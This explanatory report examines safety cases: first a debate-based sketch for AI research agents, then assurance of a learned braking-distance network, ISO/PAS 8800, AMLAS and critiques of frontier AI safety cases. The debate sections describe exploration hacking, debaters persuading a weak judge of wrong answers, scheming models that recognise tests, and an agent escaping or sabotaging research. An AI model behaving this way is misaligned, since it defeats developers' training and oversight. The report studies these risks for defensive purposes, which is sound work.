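4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, until a claim is small enough for human judgment.

This design addresses *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, Alice might argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible, so Bob can't point to the false claim. In this version, he can instead give every interval some chance of containing a factor, and Alice can't show which of his estimates is wrong.

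The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the developers keep training the agent.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

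None of the claims implies by itself that the agent is safe, so the argument does real work. The first two rest on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What could refute it | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: training has found nearly the best policies | A policy that earns a debater clearly more | Training has leveled off; results for simpler games |
| Exploration: the debaters don't avoid rewarding strategies | A rewarding strategy that a debater could use but never tries | None yet |
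| Stability: small errors about the claims don't change the answer | An argument whose outcome changes after a small error | Left blank |
| Human judgment: judges make few systematic errors | Repeated errors of one kind on questions with known answers | Proposed trial debates |

### Equilibrium and exploration

Developers can see when training has leveled off, but showing that no better policy exists elsewhere is much harder. Buhl and colleagues cite results showing that computers can find equilibria efficiently in simpler games, and they call this weak evidence.

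Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly analyzed debaters who already know how the judge decides and didn't address whether they could learn to debate well. The paper describes cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. The existence of an honest equilibrium therefore doesn't show that training will reach it.

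A more specific danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a debater avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. This debater may look like one that has finished learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this failure is possible in sufficiently capable language models.

Exploration matters even for the most checkable part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. Their theorem implies that if Bob plays well enough, this payoff is at most

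p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly, d is the depth of the debate, ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors, and η is a small allowance. With ρ = 2, d = 2 and η = 0.005, a payoff of 0.115 means that Alice is right at least 88% of the time.

But if Bob agrees with everything, Alice can earn 0.125 even when all her answers are wrong. She gets this initial reward because Bob agrees with her, and she then never challenges his estimates, so her payoff is informative only if Bob is trying to win.

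Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and seeing whether her reward falls. This check would help only if the extra training makes Bob try strategies he had avoided. They call the lack of guarantees about exploration a "major gap".

### Stability

Some kinds of argument tolerate errors better than others. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Even if a sixth of them turn out to be flawed, most of the rest still show that it works. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct is more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails.

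Buhl and colleagues weren't yet sure how to support this assumption, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the system is safe without it and needs it only to be useful. This is because Alice loses on average when she makes false arguments, whether or not they are stable. A developer could test stability by slightly changing the estimates on questions with known answers.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main result incorrect. The July 2026 version fixes the error.

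### Human judgment

The second claim compares debate with an ideal procedure that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge decide every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that this procedure would mostly reach true conclusions. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the procedure would have far too many branches to run.

They therefore break the assumption into smaller ones. One is that judges rarely make systematic errors on the small questions at the ends of the branches, which is easier to check than the agent's research. But developers can measure judges' errors only on questions whose answers they know, as in mathematics, and the agent will also work on others. The judge used in training is a simulation of human judges, so the developers also have to show that the simulation has no systematic errors of its own.

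Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but they leave open how much systematic error is acceptable. A theorem by Lechner and colleagues suggests it may be very little. For any constant d above 1, they construct a learning problem in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. For d = 20, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could cause mistakes in 20% of rounds, up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns worst-case errors, so it doesn't contradict the expectation about random ones.

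Experimental results are more encouraging but mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

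The critic helped only under a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless developers restrict them. Their debates were simpler than the kind in the safety case, but the result is a good reason not to assume that honesty is the best way to win a debate.

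*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the models. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. These two conditions are a good model for assumptions about judges because developers can measure them in advance. But five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues stress that they tested only one narrow prerequisite of the safety case.

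### Continued training and low stakes

The third claim does well on the questions about measurement. The developers would debate every answer and action in use and keep training the agent on the results, so they would measure it in use, with no separate test for it to recognize. This works only if a few mistakes can't do much harm before the next round of training.

The fourth claim relies on an explicit interface assumption. The agent works in an offline data center for, say, 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues list ways this could fail, including malicious code in the output and the agent escaping. Unlike most of the other assumptions, this one can be checked directly before the agent starts work.

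The argument also assumes that every mistake is the most harmful one possible, which is right for the worst network. But an average error rate doesn't limit the mistakes in a single run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, makes mistakes in 0.1% of them, and needs 50 mistakes to sabotage a paper. It then averages 10 mistakes per run. If they are independent, a run with 50 will practically never happen. But the same average allows 50 mistakes in one run out of five and none in the others. The argument needs a limit for every run, while the debate theorem gives only an average over questions. Continued training helps only with mistakes that the judge catches.

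The case depends mostly on exploration and human judgment. If the debaters hold back, neither their rewards nor a plateau in training shows that they have reached an equilibrium. If the judge makes systematic errors, better training can make the agent better at exploiting them. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that the sketch still had many more gaps to fill.

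### The objection that every proof assumes something

One could object that these tests hold networks to an unfair standard, because checking any assumption means relying on other assumptions. The braking proof also assumes a dry road and working brakes, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis assumes three axioms.

A conditional proof is useful when its assumption is weaker than its conclusion or easier to check. Similarly, in cryptography, Naor finds a security proof interesting if it bases a requirement that is hard to refute on an assumption that is easy to refute.

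The braking proof meets this standard. Engineers can test its assumption about the network using only images and measured distances, whereas testing the conclusion directly would require driving the car toward obstacles many times and starting again whenever they changed the controller. The assumption that the road is dry also meets the standard, since one wet patch would refute it and a road doesn't behave differently when tested.

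The debate safety case meets the standard only in part. Buhl and colleagues assume that the debaters aren't passing up substantial rewards. They could have assumed that the agent isn't scheming against its developers, but that would have been close to the conclusion, and scheming is harder to define. A single rewarding strategy that a debater avoids would refute the assumption they chose. That assumption gives researchers a definite problem to work on, and until someone solves it, developers can use the sketch to plan research but not to justify running the agent.

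## Stating a conditional guarantee in a safety case

A conditional guarantee shows what follows if a network has some property. Before a system goes into service, someone has to argue that the network has the property and that the remaining risk is acceptable. In many industries, engineers make this argument in a safety case. The debate sketch for AI research agents takes the same form. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Aircraft, railway and car makers now write them too.

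### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists mainly of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim is a statement such as "the car doesn't hit stationary obstacles". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof or a test report. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the smaller claims, and from those to the main one.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the early 1990s at the University of York. The current version, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines six main symbols. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association.)

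| Element | Symbol | Example for a braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The car doesn't hit stationary obstacles |
| Strategy (the reasoning between claims) | Parallelogram | Argument from the braking proof |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Test report 12 |
| Context | Rounded box | Dry roads in daylight |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | All hazards are on the list |
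| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The industry standard permits this method |

In a safety case diagram, a solid arrowhead means support and a hollow one means context. Only hollow arrows can point to an assumption, so you can't attach evidence to it. SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it appears.

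The rules also forbid loops, so a goal can't support itself. But an engineer can still reword the conclusion as an assumption, and the diagram will look correct. SCSC warns that using the notation doesn't prove that an argument is true.

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types:

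- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a recording of the car hitting a parked van.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the discovery that testers measured the true distances with a faulty laser.
- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the two. For example, the tests may be accurate but cover only sunny days, while the claim includes fog.

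Barrett and colleagues use the Assurance 2.0 method, in which an unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim and every claim that depends on it unsupported. For example, one open question about a laser can leave the main claim unsupported.

### A theorem with its premise in a side note

The earlier proof shows that the car with the weaker brakes never hits a stationary obstacle if its network never overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres.

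A common mistake is to present this proof as evidence for an unconditional claim. An engineer writes "the car never hits a stationary obstacle" in a rectangle, puts the proof in a circle below it, and puts the condition on the network in an oval marked "A" at the side. The diagram is valid and the proof is correct, but the proof shows only that the claim holds if the network meets the condition, and nobody has to provide evidence that it does. A manager who reads from the top sees an unconditional claim with a proof beneath it.

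The remedy is to turn the premise into a claim that needs its own evidence. The main claim, that the car doesn't hit stationary obstacles while the system is on, then rests on three smaller ones:

1. If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long, the car doesn't hit a stationary obstacle. The proof supports this.
2. In the stated operating conditions, the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long. This needs tests or a proof about the network.
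3. The system is on only in those conditions. This needs tests of the sensors that switch it off.

If nobody has evidence for the second claim yet, a GSN symbol, the hollow diamond under the rectangle, shows readers the gap. In the debate sketch, the assumption that debaters don't avoid rewarding strategies would get a diamond.

An oval is still reasonable for something readers would accept without evidence, but it is a poor choice for a property of a trained network, because nobody designed the network to have that property.

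Missing premises are also easy to overlook in arguments without theorems. Barrett and colleagues examine the claim that an AI company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. The claim rests on time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. But these limits guarantee a total of at most seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to write down such a connecting premise as a *side-claim* and support it like any other claim.

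### Adding up the chances of failure

Tests can't show that an estimate is never too long, so the second claim usually becomes a limit on how often it fails. The main claim then needs a limit as well:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the assumption holds + chance that the assumption fails.

The formula applies the theorem when the assumption holds and counts every case where the assumption fails as harm.

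Suppose a theorem limits the chance of a crash to one in a million per trip, under an assumption that fails on 1% of trips. Adding the two probabilities gives 1.0001%, so the safety case supports a limit of only about 1%. Lowering the theorem's limit to one in a billion would hardly change this, but halving the assumption's failure rate would nearly halve it.

Engineers can lower the limit if they know how often a violation of the assumption leads to a crash. If only 1 violation in 50 does, the total falls to about 0.02%, but the 1-in-50 figure then also needs evidence.

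The chance that at least one of several assumptions fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failure. If each of five assumptions fails on at most 1% of trips, at most 5% of trips involve a failed assumption, whether or not the failures are related. The limit is about 4.9% if the failures are independent, and 1% if all five assumptions fail only on the same trips, such as those in heavy rain.

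If the target is one crash in a million trips, each of the five assumptions could fail on average only once in 5 million trips, even with a theorem that rules out crashes when all five hold. Showing this for one assumption at 95% confidence would take about 15 million independent trips without a failure.

All the chances must refer to the same unit, such as one trip. Adding a failure rate per camera frame to a crash rate per trip gives a meaningless number.

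"A 1% chance that the assumption fails" could mean that the network overestimates distances on 1 trip in 100, which would leave about 100 of 10,000 trips without a guarantee. It could also mean that engineers are 99% sure the network never overestimates. The guarantee then probably holds on all 10,000 trips, but there is a small chance that it is missing on all of them. The formula gives the same limit for a single trip in both cases, but a regulator who wants to avoid many crashes at once would care about the difference.

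Barrett and colleagues compare the second meaning to trust in a weather forecaster. "It will be sunny tomorrow" is a claim about the weather, while "this forecaster is right 19 times out of 20" is a reason for 95% confidence in that claim. A safety case may need both kinds of number and should state them separately.

### A complete entry for a learned distance estimate

Engineers might write the following entry for the braking car. The test figures are invented. An "approach" starts when an obstacle comes into view and ends when the car passes it or stops.

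| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | While the system is on, the car hits a stationary obstacle in at most 13 of 100,000 approaches. |
| Conditional guarantee | If the assumption below holds, the brakes reach 5 metres per second squared and the controller decides every 0.1 seconds, the car doesn't hit a stationary obstacle. A theorem prover has checked this. |
| Assumption about the network | At every decision during an approach, the estimate is at most 3 metres too long. |
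| How engineers discharge it | They recorded 30,000 independent approaches, none of them used in training. They compared the estimates with a laser that is accurate to 0.2 metres. No estimate was more than 2.8 metres too long. |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, a dry road and a speed of up to 20 metres per second. Light and rain sensors switch the system off in other conditions. |
| Monitor | An alarm goes off if the network's estimate exceeds the radar's by more than 2 metres. |
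| Response to a violation | The car brakes fully and stores the images. Engineers review the recording within a day. |
| What retraining invalidates | The results of the 30,000 approaches, the figure in the claim and the monitor's rate of false alarms. The timing checks also lapse if the new network runs more slowly. The proof and the brake tests stay valid. |

The 13 in the claim is the sum of three limits. At 95% confidence, 30,000 approaches without a violation limit the network's failure rate to 10 in 100,000. In this example, separate tests limit brake failures to 1 in 100,000 and undetected rain or darkness to 2 in 100,000. The network accounts for most of the total, so better brakes would hardly improve the claim.

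If all three limits come from tests at 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 15%, so engineers can claim only 85% confidence in the total.

The testers use 2.8 metres instead of 3 because the laser may be wrong by 0.2 metres. The laser's accuracy is therefore a premise too, and a faulty laser would invalidate the result.

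The monitor's 2-metre limit can also be calculated. Suppose the radar is accurate to within 1 metre when it detects an obstacle. If the network's estimate is more than 3 metres too long, it exceeds the radar's by more than 2 metres, so the alarm catches every violation involving a detected obstacle. False alarms occur only when the network's estimate is at least 1 metre too long. This radar misses some stationary obstacles, so the claim doesn't rely on the radar.

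Full braking is safe with respect to the obstacle ahead if every earlier decision was correct, because the car still has enough room to stop. But unnecessary braking may cause a collision from behind, so the safety case needs a separate entry for false alarms.

Engineers should decide in advance which new results would invalidate the claim. Suppose they record another 30,000 approaches after release, for a total of 60,000. If the total includes one violation, the limit on the network's failure rate is about 8 in 100,000, and the claim still holds. If it includes two, the limit is about 10.5 in 100,000, which is above the 10 in 100,000 that the claim allows.

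### Guidance for learned components

Car makers have the most specific standards for such entries. ISO 26262, their main standard for electronic systems, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers errors that occur without a malfunction, as when a camera network misjudges a distance while its hardware and software work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI.

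The ISO document covers how to structure the safety argument, which kinds of evidence to use, and how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. It also covers re-evaluating the argument regularly during operation, and new validation and approval after retraining. It doesn't set a general limit on errors because, according to ISO, the uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too quickly, so each project has to make its own case.

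According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), developers must tell the designers of the surrounding system if the AI meets its requirements for only some inputs. The designers can then restrict its use or add other protection. This reporting requirement corresponds closely to the operating conditions in the braking entry.

Hawkins gives the example of a network that detects stop signs. He starts with how many signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the vehicle needs before it reacts. The resulting requirements include detecting a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position. They also limit false detections, partly because a sudden stop may cause a collision from behind.

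A network can meet the 95% requirement and still miss some signs entirely. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a network that never detects one sign in 20 but detects the rest in every frame meets the requirement exactly. The safety case therefore needs another claim about how the misses are spread over signs.

Hawkins next translates the requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a combined score for finding, labeling and locating objects. He notes that developers have to justify this step by showing that reaching this score satisfies the original requirements, which makes this another conditional claim.

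The University of York offers more detailed guidance called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it in a journal article. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the limits of the safety case.
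2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network.
3. Show that the training and test data fit those requirements.
4. Justify how engineers trained the network and chose among candidates.
5. Verify the network on data that its developers didn't use.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a GSN template for the argument. A conditional guarantee is most useful in the second stage, because a proof about the system can show exactly which conditions the network has to satisfy. AMLAS mainly covers networks that engineers train on labeled data before release. Paterson and colleagues say it isn't primarily meant for large language models.

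ISO 26262 also allows *safety elements out of context*, which are components that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier states its assumptions about the vehicle, and the car maker has to check them before relying on the supplier's evidence. This is a contract in the assume-guarantee sense. For a distance network, the assumptions might include the height of the camera and a controller that tolerates errors of 3 metres. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) groups such elements with reused parts and off-the-shelf software, which may have no safety record.

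Much of this guidance is about to change:

- **ISO/PAS 8800:** ISO published it in December 2024 and now lists it for revision. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered a project for a full standard's first part, on terms and concepts. The general requirements will be in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which has the same registration date.
- **Supporting reports:** In June 2026, work began on two reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. (DIN is the German standards institute.)
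- **ISO 26262:** A 12-week ballot on drafts for the next edition opened on October 14, 2026. The drafts include the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* and a part on supporting processes from ISO. The certification company behind UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) expected publication in 2027, with new material on machine learning.

### The York critique of frontier AI safety cases

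Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no comparable standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published several sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work takes the term from older industries but leaves out much of their method.

Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to the focus on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished model, but Feakins and colleagues want them to cover the choice of training data, the training method, monitoring after release and eventual retirement.

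They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Placing a theorem under an unconditional claim is a similar mistake, because readers can't see which premises connect the theorem to the claim.

One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In their third complaint, Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm. They warn that without a careful list of hazards, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision people have already made.

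These are fair criticisms of cases that rely only on tests before release. They apply less well to the debate sketch, where two of the four main claims concern training and continued training during use. The sketches are also early attempts to find out what evidence would be needed, and they usually state their own gaps.

Feakins and colleagues expect even an established method like formal verification to struggle with general-purpose networks. They add that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the risk seems infinitely severe. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets developers stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But an infinite harm would justify unlimited effort under this principle too.

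Their example, a GSN diagram for two hazards (deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction) with evidence from published research, has similar difficulties. They cite a training method that reportedly reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. By the addition rule, a remaining chance of nearly 1% would dominate the total risk in almost any safety case that relied on the model not scheming. The figure also comes from tests, which a scheming model might recognize as tests.

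A more basic objection is that safety cases make people reason badly. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wants developers to focus on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. In practice, that depends on whether reviewers look for reasons to reject the case.

### Keeping a record of doubts

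Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for such reasons. They reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often record defeaters inconsistently, or don't explain why they dismissed one. From the papers and their own experience, they derived 16 criteria and arranged them under six questions. A card for the braking car might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
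|---|---|
| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer with experience of camera systems |
| What is the doubt? | The network may overestimate the distance to white trailers against a bright sky. The reviewer found few such cases in the test data. |
| When did it arise? | During the review of version 4, before release |
| Where does it apply? | To the network's distance estimate, in bright daylight |
| Why does it matter? | Only 12 of the 30,000 test approaches involved such a trailer. |
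| How will engineers deal with it? | They will record 3,000 more approaches to such trailers and keep the system off on freight routes until then. They will reopen the card if the camera changes. |

With only twelve successes, the failure rate for these trailers could still be as high as about 22%. This hardly matters where such trailers are as rare as they were in the tests. But if they made up 5% of approaches on a freight route, the network could fail in up to 1.1% of all approaches on that route, which is more than 80 times the limit in the claim.

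Gohar and colleagues also want cards to preserve rejected objections and any risk left after a fix. This would help new staff, who otherwise can't tell whether earlier engineers considered a problem. The proposal is sensible but largely untested, with two case studies and no user trials. A card also can't help with a doubt nobody has raised.

### Whether a confidence figure means anything

Some researchers want to calculate a single probability that the main claim of a safety case is true. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the claim that a company could detect a new cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave the three supporting claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives 43%, and including the four side-claims lowers the result to 20%. Adding up the doubts about all seven claims instead gives a lower limit of zero for the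 main claim's probability.

They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident. Each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, and those seven were only a small part of the full safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future cyberattacks. They list independence between the claims as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the probabilities requires it. Adding the doubts gives a valid upper limit on the total doubt even if the claims are related.

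Critics think such calculations give a false impression of precision. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proponents mostly illustrated their methods with examples and seldom tested them. Some methods gave implausible results. In a separate set of interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Several doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to one reliable number.

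Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, reply that their method avoids these problems because it assigns probabilities only after reviewers have checked the logic. It also errs on the side of caution. Yet they agree that the final figure means little by itself, and they recommend using it to compare arguments or to find the claims where more evidence would help most. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the calculation is worth the effort.

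Barrett and colleagues hope to make the inputs less subjective by having several language models act as a panel of experts. This would make the figures easier to reproduce but wouldn't make them accurate, since models with similar training data may share the same mistakes.

Engineers may also assign a claim a high probability when the evidence adds little support for it. If they were 98% sure of the claim before a test and 98.5% sure afterwards, most of their confidence predated the test. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares confidence before and after each piece of evidence. A second test adds the most support when its result would be unlikely if the claim were false, so a radar comparison may add more than another thousand images from the same road.

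The critics are right about figures that nobody can check, such as the probability that AI debaters are hiding a rewarding strategy. That probability is a personal judgment, and using it in a calculation does not make it a measurement. An estimate of a distance network's failure rate, by contrast, can be checked against new recordings.

However, even rough judgments can show that a claim is too strong. Suppose a developer wants to claim a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but its experts are only 90% sure of a premise that the argument needs. The argument then leaves up to a 10% chance of disaster, so it can't support the claim. Experts saying they are 99.9999% sure wouldn't be enough to support it either, because they may be overconfident.
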